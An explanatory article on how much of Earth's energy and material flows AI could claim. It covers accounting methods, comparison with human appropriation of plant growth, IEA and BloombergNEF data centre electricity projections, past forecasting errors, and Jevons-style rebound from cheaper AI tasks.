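# How much of Earth's energy and material flows advanced AI could claim

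## How energy and material flows are counted

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems need electricity, chips, metals, water, land and somewhere to put their waste heat. Industrial ecology, the field that tracks energy and materials through an economy, studies how large those needs could become compared with what the Earth supplies and what people already take. Most of the work is accounting, and the results can change by a factor of ten depending on what analysts count, over what period, and to whom they attribute it.

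### Units and boundaries

A flow is an amount per unit of time, such as the copper that mines produce in a year. A stock is an amount that exists at a given time, such as the copper now in wires, motors and roofs. The copper in a data centre comes from one or two years' flow and may then stay in the building for decades.

Power is the rate at which energy is used, just as speed is the rate at which distance is covered. A terawatt (TW) is a trillion watts. One terawatt sustained for a year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy, or 31.5 exajoules (EJ), a unit energy statisticians often use. When a company announces a one-gigawatt data centre, it is giving the rate at which the site can draw electricity. The site's annual energy use depends on how much of that capacity it uses on average.

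Primary energy is energy in the form in which people first capture it, such as coal, oil, gas, reactor heat, wind or sunlight. Electricity mostly comes from converting one of these, which loses some of the energy. In a foreword to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), Phil MacDonald of the think tank Ember writes that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as waste heat. Our World in Data explains that until 2025 the Institute divided the output of sources that burn no fuel by the efficiency of a typical fuel-burning plant, about 40%, so it counted 100 TWh of solar electricity as 250 TWh. The Institute now uses the "physical energy content" method, which counts wind and solar power as the electricity they deliver. AI's share of world energy therefore depends on its power plants as well as its chips. A terawatt of computing takes two terawatts of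 primary energy if the electricity comes from gas plants that are 50% efficient, but only one if it comes from solar panels.

Operational demands come from running equipment, such as the electricity a chip draws. Embodied demands come from making it, such as the electricity used by the chip factory and the diesel burned at the copper mine. An estimate's system boundary determines which parts of the supply chain it includes. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) collects cases in which changing that boundary changed the result. A team at Google predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of training AI models would level off and then shrink, but the team had counted only training. Other researchers found that emissions almost double when the count includes what data centres do before and after training, including answering users. Adrien Berthelot and co-authors also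 included users' own devices, the networks and the web servers. They found that one year of a generative AI service took as much metal and mineral as making 5,659 smartphones. Nearly all of it went into user equipment and web servers, which an estimate limited to AI processors would have missed. Measurement cannot settle whether a laptop that its owner would have bought anyway should count towards AI's footprint.

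### Three methods

Material flow analysis follows one substance, or all materials together, through a territory over a period. The analyst feeds in statistics on mining, trade, manufacturing and waste, and gets out a balance sheet that rests on the conservation of mass:

inputs = outputs + change in stock

If a country mines and imports a total of 100 tonnes of copper, exports 30 and throws away 20, its stock grows by 50 tonnes. Analysts often calculate an unmeasured quantity as the remainder in this way, and the usual error is that it absorbs the mistakes in all the other quantities. Totals by weight also count a tonne of gravel the same as a tonne of gallium.

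Life-cycle assessment starts from a product or service instead. The analyst chooses a unit, such as a thousand chatbot answers, and adds up the inputs and emissions at each stage from mining to disposal. The result is an amount per unit, such as litres of water, grams of copper or kilograms of carbon dioxide. The typical error is truncation, because the list of inputs has to stop somewhere. It might include the chip factory's electricity but not the machines that built the factory. Each omission may be small, but all of them lower the total. Disposal is also poorly documented. Tubaro reports that more than three-quarters of electronic waste goes unrecorded.

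Input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, avoids truncation by beginning with the whole economy. Its raw material is a table of what each industry buys from every other. Let *A* hold those purchases per dollar of output, *y* what final users buy, and *x* what all industries must produce in total. Then

x = Ax + y, which gives x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

where *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse adds up the endless chain of suppliers, y + Ay + A²y and so on. In an economy with a single industry that uses up 20 cents of its own product per dollar of output, a dollar of final demand requires 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25 dollars of production. Multiplying each industry's output by its energy or metal use per dollar turns money into joules or tonnes. (The same tables, with one year's output serving as the next year's equipment, also underlie models of how fast an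 economy can grow.)

Input-output tables average across different products, which can distort the estimate for any one of them. A table may have one row for all electronic components, so a dollar spent on an advanced AI chip is assigned as much copper as a dollar spent on a cheap circuit board. If a chip designer doubles its prices, the calculated copper doubles too, even though no more copper has been mined. This probably raises estimates for AI hardware, which has high profit margins, while truncation (leaving out parts of the supply chain) lowers life-cycle figures. Many analysts combine the two methods, using process data for the largest stages of production and input-output tables for the many smaller ones.

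### A precedent: how much plant growth people take

Ecologists have spent half a century asking what share of a planetary flow one species takes. The flow is net primary production, the carbon that plants fix by photosynthesis minus what they burn to stay alive. It feeds every animal, every fungus and most microbes. The human share goes by the name human appropriation of net primary production, or HANPP. Haberl, Erb and Krausmann (2014), in *Human Appropriation of Net Primary Production*, define it as the growth that natural vegetation would achieve without any land use, minus the growth left in ecosystems after harvest. Equivalently:

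HANPP = growth harvested + growth prevented by land use

Harvest here includes plant parts killed in the process, such as roots and branches. Prevented growth includes what a forest would have grown on land now covered by a car park. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* (Matej, Weidinger and colleagues, 2025) puts harvest in 2020 at 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon and prevented growth at 1.4 billion. Together they come to 11.7 billion tonnes, or 19% of potential plant growth of 62.3 billion. On the world's cropland, prevented growth was negative, at −0.9 billion tonnes, because fertiliser and irrigation made crops grow more than the vegetation they had replaced.

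The first estimate, by the ecologists Robert Whittaker and Gene Likens in 1973, came to about 3% and worried few people. In 1986 Peter Vitousek and colleagues published three figures for one planet at one time:

- 3%, counting only the plants that people and their livestock use directly;
- 27%, adding all growth on cropland and tree plantations, the by-products of logging, and land clearing and fires;
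- 39%, adding the growth lost where people had converted or degraded the land.

The last figure became famous, and some writers argued that if humanity already took 40%, its numbers and consumption could not multiply much further. Haberl and colleagues report that this argument lost credibility because harvests and economies can grow without a matching rise in appropriation. *Quantifying and mapping the human appropriation of net primary production* (Haberl, Erb and colleagues, 2007) put appropriation at 15.6 billion tonnes of carbon a year, which Scientific American reported as 23.8% of potential growth. *Global human appropriation of net primary production doubled in the 20th century* (Krausmann, Erb and colleagues, 2013) supports their point with its finding that the share rose from 13% in 1910 to 25% in 2005, while population grew fourfold and economic output seventeenfold. Appropriation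 grew more slowly mainly because crop yields rose, which took fossil energy and harmed soil and wildlife. Multiplying today's figures could therefore overstate AI's future demands, because demand per unit of output can fall substantially in a century.

People's share of plant growth is still usually summarized as "about a quarter", but newer figures are both higher and lower. The *Planetary Health Check 2025* from Planetary Boundaries Science puts it at 30%, according to the Arcadia Foundation, against a proposed safe limit of 10%. *A global land-use data cube 1992–2020* gives 19% for 2020, but it uses a lower estimate of what cattle eat than earlier studies did, among other changes of method, so its figure does not show that people have begun to take less. Estimates of potential growth also vary. Most vegetation models put it near 60 billion tonnes of carbon, but one gives 78 billion, which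 would cut 19% to 15%. Even so, Haberl and colleagues attribute most of the spread in published figures to differences in definition. When researchers recalculated Vitousek's three versions with much richer data for the year 2000, they got roughly the same numbers he had.

An area-based count assigns a harvest to the land where it happens, while a consumption-based count assigns it to whoever uses the product. AI's copper may come from Chile and its chips from Taiwan, so only a consumption-based count will measure what AI uses. Another lesson that applies to AI is that reducing pressure on one flow can increase pressure on another. Krausmann and colleagues estimated that harvesting an extra 250 EJ of plants a year for energy, about 8 TW, could raise the human share of plant growth to 44% by 2050.

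### World totals

Expressing AI's claim on a flow as a share requires a figure for the whole flow. The electricity figure comes from Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), whose exact demand figure Switchgear Magazine reports. The figure for material extraction comes from the UN Environment Programme's *Global Resources Outlook 2024*, the one for copper from the US Geological Survey, and the one for water withdrawal from AQUASTAT, the database of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Withdrawal is all water taken from a source, and consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. The consumption figure, from Arjen Hoekstra and Mesfin Mekonnen's *The water footprint of humanity* (2012), is the oldest in the table. The figure for absorbed sunlight is about 240 watts per square metre, from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on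 Climate Change (IPCC), multiplied by the Earth's surface area.

| Quantity | World total | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | 31,779 TWh (3.6 TW) | 2025 | Ember |
| Primary energy supply | just over 600 EJ (19 TW) | 2025 | Energy Institute |
| Material extraction | about 107 billion tonnes | 2024 | UN Environment Programme |
| Copper from mines | about 23 million tonnes | 2024 | US Geological Survey |
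| Water withdrawal | about 4,000 km³ | around 2020 | FAO |
| Water consumption | about 1,000 km³ | 1996–2005 average | Hoekstra and Mekonnen |
| Land, without Antarctica and inland waters | 131.6 million km² | 2020 | Matej and colleagues |
| Potential plant growth on land | 62.3 billion tonnes of carbon | 2020 | Matej and colleagues |
| Sunlight absorbed by the Earth | about 122,000 TW | recent average | IPCC |

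All rows except land area are yearly flows or continuous rates. Even the electricity figure depends on what is counted. The International Energy Agency (IEA) gives 28,600 TWh for the same year in *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. Most of the gap between the IEA and Ember figures is probably electricity lost in the grid or used by the power plants themselves, which Ember includes.

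A large share means different things in different rows. Electricity, copper and water use measure human activity, which can grow, so an AI claim equal to 100% of today's electricity would require the world to double its generation. The planet supplies a limited amount of land, plant growth and sunlight, and claiming 100% of those would leave nothing for anyone else. Water can be measured against either current use or available supply. *Human Domination of Earth's Ecosystems*, by Vitousek, Mooney and colleagues, compared human use with the accessible supply of surface fresh water in the 1990s and found that people already used more than half.

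### The claim formula and four reference sizes

With a total in hand, AI's share is

claim = (installed AI power × demand per unit of power) ÷ world total

A campus of AI data centres that draws one gigawatt all year uses 1 GW × 8,760 hours = 8,760 GWh, or 8.76 TWh. That is 0.028% of the world's 31,779 TWh of electricity. By the household equivalents in IEA's *Artificial intelligence*, the campus uses as much electricity as a million homes, and it draws as much power as 40 to 100 traditional data centres. If it averaged 80% of its full power, it would use 7.0 TWh, so "installed power" in the formula must mean average draw, or the demand term must correct for the difference.

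Metals and other embodied demands take one more step to count because builders buy them once and then keep them. If equipment lasts *L* years and the fleet grows by a fraction *g* each year, yearly purchases are roughly (1/*L* + *g*) times the material in the fleet. With a ten-year life and no growth, yearly copper purchases would be a tenth of AI's copper stock. At 30% growth they would be four-tenths, mostly for expansion.

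Data centres can use a much larger share of electricity in one country than they do globally. Data centres of all kinds used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the IEA, while Tubaro cites a share of around 20% in Ireland.

Four sizes of continuous AI electricity use, each ten times the one before, make convenient fixed points for comparison:

| AI power | Electricity per year | Relative to world electricity, 2025 | Relative to primary energy supply, 2025 |
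|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 TW | 876 TWh | 2.8% | 0.5% |
| 1 TW | 8,760 TWh | 28% | 5% |
| 10 TW | 87,600 TWh | 2.8 times | 53% |
| 100 TW | 876,000 TWh | 28 times | 5.3 times |

The last column counts AI's electricity as it arrives. Fuel-burning plants would roughly double those figures.

At 0.1 TW, AI would use as much power as a hundred of the one-gigawatt campuses. Over a year, that is 876 TWh, a little below the 950 TWh that the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030, which is slightly more electricity than Japan uses now. One terawatt is about five-sixths of the output of all the world's coal-fired power stations, which Ember puts at 10,476 TWh for 2025.

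Ten terawatts is about half the energy people now obtain from all sources, and it approaches the amount they take from plants. A gram of plant carbon holds roughly 37 kilojoules, so the 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon that people appropriate each year hold energy equivalent to about 14 TW. By the same conversion, all potential plant growth on land comes to about 73 TW. AI at 100 TW would use more energy than that, but less than a thousandth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

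## How much electricity AI uses and is expected to use

Data centres of all kinds used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 (IEA, 2026, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*), an average draw of 55 gigawatts (GW). That was 17% more than in 2024, while the world's total electricity demand grew by 3%, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres, which are built mainly around specialised chips, grew by 50%.

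The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies they used about 150 TWh that year. That is an average of 17 GW, half a percent of the world's electricity and about a sixth of the smallest reference size, 0.1 TW. Their use grew by 50% in 2025, which implies they accounted for roughly 50 of the 70 TWh that all data centres added that year.

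All of these numbers are estimates. Conventional data centres run some AI, AI-focused ones do some other work, and companies publish little about either. Four of the largest operators (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta) together used 110 TWh in 2024, but the IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water use. Other analysts get somewhat different totals for 2025. City AM's *Data centres to consume tenth of global power by 2050* reports an estimate of 500 TWh from the research firm BloombergNEF. According to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026), the consultancy Gartner forecasts 565 TWh for 2026, up 26% from 2025, which implies about 450 TWh in 2025.

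Estimates for single countries differ more. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimates that data centres use 256 TWh in the United States and 74 TWh in China, according to E&E News' *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%*. The growth rates in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025) imply about 185 TWh for the United States and 100 TWh for China in 2024. Chinese data centres' electricity use is very unlikely to have fallen by a quarter in a year, so the two organisations must be counting different things.

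### Projections to 2030 and 2035

The IEA's central projection for data centre electricity use in 2030 has hardly changed. It was 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh in April 2026, around 3% of world electricity. The *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy consumption could double by 2030 straining grids, IEA warns* (2026). That figure is from the Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed even if they are not yet in force (Evans 2026, Carbon Brief).

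Doubling in five years requires growth of about 14% a year, a little below the 17% of 2025. The IEA expects a much sharper slowdown for AI-focused data centres, from 50% growth in 2025 to an average of 25% a year. If their electricity use kept growing at 50% a year, they alone would use about 1,140 TWh in 2030, more than the IEA expects all data centres to use. The agency assumes a slowdown because shortages of memory chips, turbines and grid connections limit how fast anyone can build.

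The IEA expects those limits to loosen after 2030, and its projections diverge from then on. Its 2025 report described four cases for 2035, and the 2026 update kept that framework but added that electricity use after 2030 could exceed even the highest case. BloombergNEF's *Data Center Power Demand Is Set to Surge, Raising New Climate Challenges* (2026), which Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned, forecasts that data centres will use 2,354 TWh in 2035, more than in the IEA's highest case.

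| Projection for 2035, all data centres | Electricity | Average power | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, Headwinds | about 700 TWh | 0.08 TW | Slow adoption of AI, delays in building |
| IEA, High Efficiency | about 970 TWh | 0.11 TW | Central demand, faster gains in efficiency |
| IEA, Base | about 1,200 TWh | 0.14 TW | Central trends in demand and supply |
| IEA, Lift-Off | over 1,700 TWh | 0.19 TW | Strong adoption, supply problems solved |
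| BloombergNEF | 2,354 TWh | 0.27 TW | Not comparable with the IEA's cases |

The Base figure is calculated from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off is about 45% above it. The highest forecast is more than three times the lowest, but all are well below 1 TW. BloombergNEF equates its figure of 2,354 TWh with 7% of world electricity. The IEA's Lift-Off Case implies a larger world total for 2035, about 39,000 TWh, of which 2,354 TWh would be 6%.

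### How a projection is built

The IEA builds its projection from hardware. It starts with industry forecasts of how many accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, manufacturers will ship each year. Multiplying by the power each needs, with its share of the server around it, gives the gigawatts of new equipment. Adding up several years' shipments and taking away retired machines gives the working fleet. Servers rarely draw their full rated power, so the next step is to multiply by their average load. The last is overhead, the extra electricity for cooling and power conversion. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness, the ratio of a site's total electricity to what its computing equipment uses. In short:

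electricity per year = rated power of working servers × average load × overhead ratio × 8,760 hours

Some of the inputs are public. In the IEA's Base Case, yearly accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, and about 20 GW of accelerated servers enter service each year by 2030. The best large data centres use 1.1 to 1.2 times as much electricity as their IT equipment alone, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 times at older sites.

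A rough version of the calculation also assumes that power per accelerator stays constant, so that a 2.2-fold rise to 20 GW in 2030 means shipments of 9 GW in 2025, and that shipments grow by the same amount each year. It further assumes that servers last five years and run at 60% of rated power, with an overhead ratio of 1.2. Shipments from 2026 to 2029 then total 58 GW. On average over 2030, the fleet also includes half of that year's shipments and the half of the 2025 shipments not yet retired, which brings it to 72.5 GW. That fleet would use 72.5 GW × 0.6 × 1.2 × 8,760 hours, or about 460 TWh, close to the IEA's 465.

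Changing one assumption at a time shows which matters most:

| Assumption | Central value | Range tried | Electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working life of a server | 5 years | 4 to 6 years | 390 to 500 TWh |
| Overhead ratio | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.6 | 420 to 610 TWh |
| Average load | 60% | 40% to 80% | 300 to 610 TWh |
| Growth in yearly shipments | about 17% a year | none to 50% a year | 280 to 940 TWh |

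The six-year case assumes shipments of 6 GW in 2024. Shipments affect the total most because their growth compounds, while the load cannot exceed 100% and the overhead ratio cannot fall below 1. Because shipments are measured in gigawatts, raising the power per chip has the same effect as shipping more chips. The formula has no term for chip efficiency. More efficient chips do more computing per kilowatt-hour, but they lower total electricity use only if customers then buy fewer of them or run them less.

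A calculation can arrive at 460 TWh with the wrong inputs, because errors can cancel. The total would be the same if manufacturers shipped 20 GW every year from 2026 and the servers ran at 46% of rated power. Better data on what the servers do would help to distinguish such cases. The IEA notes that the companies that have disclosed energy use per query have not said how they will divide their planned capacity among training, video, agents and other work. Ordinary text queries would need very little of that capacity.

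### Rival forecasts and company plans

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the standard American study and also bases its estimates on counts of equipment. It estimates that the country's data centres used 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of its electricity, and projects that they will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. The IEA's 2025 projection implies that they will use about 425 TWh in 2030, which is within the Berkeley range for 2028.

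Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated from chip sales that the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The IEA's 150 TWh is an average of only 17 GW, but most of the gap may be because Epoch estimated capacity at the end of a year of rapid building, while the IEA estimated average use over the whole year. In 2025, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute also projected that AI in the United States alone could need more than 50 GW of capacity by 2030. The IEA's 465 TWh for AI-focused centres worldwide is an average of 53 GW, so their forecast seems higher than the IEA's, even allowing for idle capacity.

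BloombergNEF has revised its forecasts much more than the IEA has. In December 2025 it raised its forecast for American data centres in 2035 from 78 GW to 106 GW (Marshall, 2025, *Data center boom may need 36% more power than previously thought*), and in 2026 it nearly doubled that figure, to 194 GW. The December revision included about 140 newly announced projects, so the two forecasters probably differ partly because of their methods. New announcements raise a forecast based on announced projects, but they don't affect one based on chip shipments until chipmakers expect to sell more chips.

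Companies' own plans are larger. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that the company had committed to about 30 GW of computing capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in January 2026 that his company planned to build tens of gigawatts this decade and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time.

The IEA estimates that a cutting-edge AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including chips. At that rate, 30 GW would cost $1.2 to $1.5 trillion, so Altman's two numbers are consistent. But OpenAI's commitments are ambitious. They alone would take more than a third of the $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030 implied by the IEA's projection for all the world's data centres. The $715 billion that leading cloud companies have announced for capital spending in 2026 would buy 14 to 18 GW if all of it went into cutting-edge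 AI data centres.

### Why announced capacity exceeds what gets built and used

Texas has the clearest public data. By December 2024, large electricity users, about three-quarters of them data centres, had asked the state's grid operator for 63 GW of connections. The queue grew to 130 GW by April 2025 and over 230 GW by January 2026. The highest demand ever recorded in Texas is 85 GW. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to IET. Requests in Alberta, Canada, also exceeded peak demand, and the grid operator set a temporary cap of 1.2 GW.

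Most of this capacity will not be built on the schedule its developers propose, and some will never be built. A place in a queue has usually cost little compared with a data centre, so a developer who wants one site may apply for several. Grid operators are now asking for larger deposits and proof that a project is ready. Projects also fail for lack of money, equipment or local consent. The IEA cites a count of 20 American projects, worth $98 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. For comparison with the Texas queue, the most data centre capacity the United States has connected to its grids in a year is 7.1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware.

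Finished sites don't use all their capacity either. Developers often ask for a larger connection than they need at first, then fill the building with servers over several years. The servers run below their rated power, and operators keep some capacity in reserve. City AM reports BloombergNEF's figures for 2025 as 84 GW of capacity and 500 TWh of electricity use, which works out to an average draw of 57 GW, or 68% of capacity.

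If a quarter of the 230 GW Texas queue were built and ran at 68% of capacity, its average load would be 39 GW. That would still equal nearly half of the grid's 85 GW peak. The quarter is only an illustration, because nobody knows what share will be built. For that reason, the IEA treats project pipelines as an unreliable guide to future demand.

### Where the load falls

Data centres cluster where there are fast networks, customers, power and tax breaks. The IEA finds that they use 20% to 30% of the electricity in some of the states and metropolitan regions that host clusters. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. The Electric Power Research Institute estimated that they used about 26% of the electricity in Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, in 2023.

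Doubling data centres' electricity use adds more to total demand where they already account for a large share of it. If data centres in Virginia doubled their use and everyone else's stayed the same, their share would rise from 26% to 41%, and the state would need a quarter more electricity. Doubling data centres' use worldwide would add less than 2% to global demand.

Data centres still seem to be clustering. The IEA defines a cluster as at least 500 megawatts of data centres within a radius of 100 km. Clusters hold about 60% of the world's capacity now, and they would hold over 70% if developers completed every announced project. In the United States, 19 of 21 large AI data centres under construction are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people, according to an IEA presentation by Kauf (2026), *Key questions on energy and AI*. Europe's planned sites are more scattered.

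In 2025, the IEA projected that the United States and China would account for nearly 80% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030. American data centres used about 540 kilowatt-hours per resident in 2024, while those in Africa used less than one. BloombergNEF expects data centres to use 12% of American electricity in 2030 and 20% in 2035. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that total American electricity demand will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres as a major cause.

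### The record of past forecasts

For more than 25 years, people have been predicting that computers would overwhelm the power grid. *Dig More Coal: The PCs Are Coming*, a 1999 Forbes article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills, estimated that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity. It said it was reasonable to expect the digital economy to use half of the grid's output within a decade, but the actual share never came close to that. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the 8% estimate was about eight times too high, largely because it assumed that each machine drew far more power than it did.

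Anders Andrae and Tomas Edler made a more careful attempt in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015). They combined expected growth in data traffic with assumptions about how fast equipment would become more efficient. In their worst case, all communication technology would use 51% of the world's electricity in 2030. For data centres alone, they projected about 1,100 TWh in the best case, 3,000 in the expected case and 7,900 in the worst. The IEA's latest figure of roughly 1,000 TWh is below even their best case, although it includes an AI boom they did not foresee.

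Eric Masanet and colleagues explained much of the gap in *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-Use Estimates* (2020). They counted servers, drives and cooling equipment and found that data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%. The amount of computing, measured in tasks running on servers, grew 6.5-fold over the same period, which implies that energy per unit of computing fell by about 20% a year. A forecaster who predicted the growth in computing exactly but assumed that energy per unit would fall by 10% a year would have expected data centres to use about 540 TWh in 2018, more than two and a half times the actual figure.

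Later projections were too low. In 2016 the Berkeley group, whose bottom-up method had exposed the earlier exaggerations, projected that American data centres would use about 73 TWh in 2020. Its 2024 report found that they had used 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. The IEA estimates that data centres' electricity use worldwide grew 12% a year over the five years to 2024. A forecast that assumed efficiency gains would keep cancelling growth, as they had in the 2010s, would have missed this increase.

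Part of the explanation is that some savings of the 2010s can happen only once. Companies moved their work from small, half-idle server rooms to large cloud data centres that kept their machines busy and used much less electricity for cooling. Lowering a site's overhead ratio from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts its electricity use by a quarter, but a site already at 1.1 can save at most 9%, even by eliminating all overhead. Leading AI processors still gain 30% to 40% in performance per watt each year, but electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025.

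The record of past forecasts is a good reason to distrust those that assume demand will grow fast while the energy used per unit of demand falls slowly. The IEA's projection for 2030 instead counts the machines that manufacturers expect to sell, so it could still be far too high or too low if those sales forecasts are badly wrong. The handful of past forecasts is too small a sample to give today's numbers an error bar, and it is a selective one, since several are famous because they failed.

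Growth of 17% in 2025, the only year that can be checked so far, was in line with the projection the IEA published that year. This growth was easy to predict because most of the equipment was already on order when the agency published. Forecasts for 2030 can also rely partly on chip factories and power equipment that companies are already building or buying, but forecasts for 2035 have very little of this to rely on. If servers last about five years, almost none of the machines that will be running in 2035 have been designed yet.

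## Why more efficient computing may not reduce total energy use

The IEA finds that the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, a pace unprecedented in the history of energy. Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025, one thirty-third of what it used a year earlier. AI's total electricity use still rose because people gave AI more tasks and many of the new tasks were much bigger.

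### Cheaper tasks and bigger ones

Better chips explain only a small part of the tenfold fall, since their yearly gain of 30% to 40% is a factor of 1.4 at most. Software contributes more. Research cited by the IEA found that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance has halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold fall each year. Together, chips and software give a factor of about four. The rest presumably comes from companies processing many users' requests in one batch, storing numbers with fewer digits and using small models for easy questions. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score on a test also fell, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test, although prices also reflect competition and profit margins.

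Newer kinds of AI tasks use much more energy than simple text answers. Counting only the processors, the IEA estimates that a text answer from a medium-sized model uses 0.05 Wh, while a task for an agent, a system that plans and carries out several steps by itself, uses about 50 Wh if the model also reasons at length. This assumes a modest agent that calls its model only four to six times. For a user who switches from the first kind of task to the second, the thousandfold increase cancels three years of tenfold annual efficiency gains. Generating video can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than generating text.

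The world makes about ten billion internet searches a day. The same number of AI queries would use 3.65 TWh a year at 1 Wh each, a high estimate for text. That is less than 1% of the electricity data centres use now. At 50 Wh each, the queries would use about 180 TWh a year, more than all AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Kauf points out that the electricity data centres use today could generate more text than all the world's adults could read in a year. Reading speed therefore limits demand for text that people read, but not the use of agents, which can work all day with nobody waiting for an answer.

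### Rebound and the tipping point

Rebound is the rise in use of a service that follows when efficiency makes it cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned far more coal after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each job. Economists now call it the Jevons paradox when rebound is strong enough to increase total use of the resource.

Whether that happens depends on the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when cost falls by 1%. If the cost of a task is *c*, then

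number of tasks ∝ c^(−e)

If the energy per task falls in proportion to its cost, then

total energy = number of tasks × energy per task ∝ c^(−e) × c = c^(1 − e)

When *e* is less than 1, a fall in cost reduces total energy. When *e* is greater than 1, it increases it.

Suppose a service uses 10 TWh a year, and the cost and energy of each task fall tenfold. With an elasticity of 0.7, people run 10^0.7, or 5.0, times as many tasks, so the service uses 5.0 TWh. It would have used 1 TWh if the number of tasks had stayed constant, so rebound cancels about 45% of the expected saving. With an elasticity of 1.2, people run 15.8 times as many tasks, and the service uses 15.8 TWh.

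The same calculation can be applied to the IEA's High Efficiency Case for 2035, in which data centres use about 970 TWh, compared with 1,200 TWh in the Base Case. The IEA assumes the same demand for digital services in both cases, which amounts to an elasticity of zero. If the cost of each service fell in line with the energy it needs, an elasticity of 0.7 would raise the total to about 1,130 TWh, and an elasticity of 1.2 would raise it to 1,250 TWh, above the Base Case.

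In practice, cost and energy don't fall at the same rate. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running one kilowatt of a cutting-edge AI data centre for five years costs about $3,500, less than a tenth of what it costs to build and equip. A chip that halves electricity use but costs the same per unit of computing would hardly change the price of a task, so it would cause little rebound through price. Better software has a stronger effect, because it saves chips as well as electricity. If the cost of a task falls by a factor *p* and its energy by a factor *q*, total energy changes by p^e ÷ q, and the tipping point is

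e = ln q ÷ ln p

When cost falls tenfold and energy only fivefold, the tipping point is 0.7 instead of 1.

A power shortage can also cause rebound without a change in price. If a company has more customers than its grid connection can serve, it will use gains in chip efficiency to do more computing with the same electricity.

### What is known about demand for AI

Nobody has a good estimate of *e* for AI as a whole. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) found no estimate for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that dominates AI computing. The closest substitutes it found were two studies of rented cloud computers. One estimated an elasticity of 1.2 for Amazon's early cloud service in 2013, and the more recent one estimated about 0.5.

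Data on language models come mainly from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models and pay by the token, a word or piece of a word. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared these hosts day by day, which holds the quality of the model constant, and found an elasticity of 1.11. But when one host cuts its price, many of its new customers come from other hosts, and their switching doesn't add to total use. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the elasticity of the whole market is substantially smaller, and that their result counts against a Jevons paradox in the short run. They draw no conclusion about the long run, since firms may take years to decide how much to use AI.

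Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, estimate an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical version of a model. This could be too low, because expensive models may have advantages that the data do not capture. It is also hard to reconcile with how companies set prices, since a seller facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price. Like the 1.11 estimate, the 0.7 mostly measures how buyers choose among sellers.

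*GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that after a discount on two of OpenAI's models, daily tokens rose 5.6-fold for one and 13.8-fold for the other, and their combined share of OpenRouter's traffic rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Competitors' share fell, so part of the increase was probably work that users moved from competitors' models.

The elasticity implied by long-run trends is much higher, but it includes growth that falling prices did not cause. OpenRouter's traffic grew from 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues, while the price of a given level of capability fell by 71% a year. Over the whole period, the price fell 27-fold and use rose 14,000-fold. If the lower price had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be almost 3. Some of the growth came from new customers joining the platform, and some came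 because models became able to do work that no model could do in 2024 at any price.

Spending is a useful check because it rises after a price cut only if *e* is greater than 1 or demand is growing for other reasons. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that the spending index used in the June story had started to fall, and that cheaper tokens were not producing a surge in demand for the best models.

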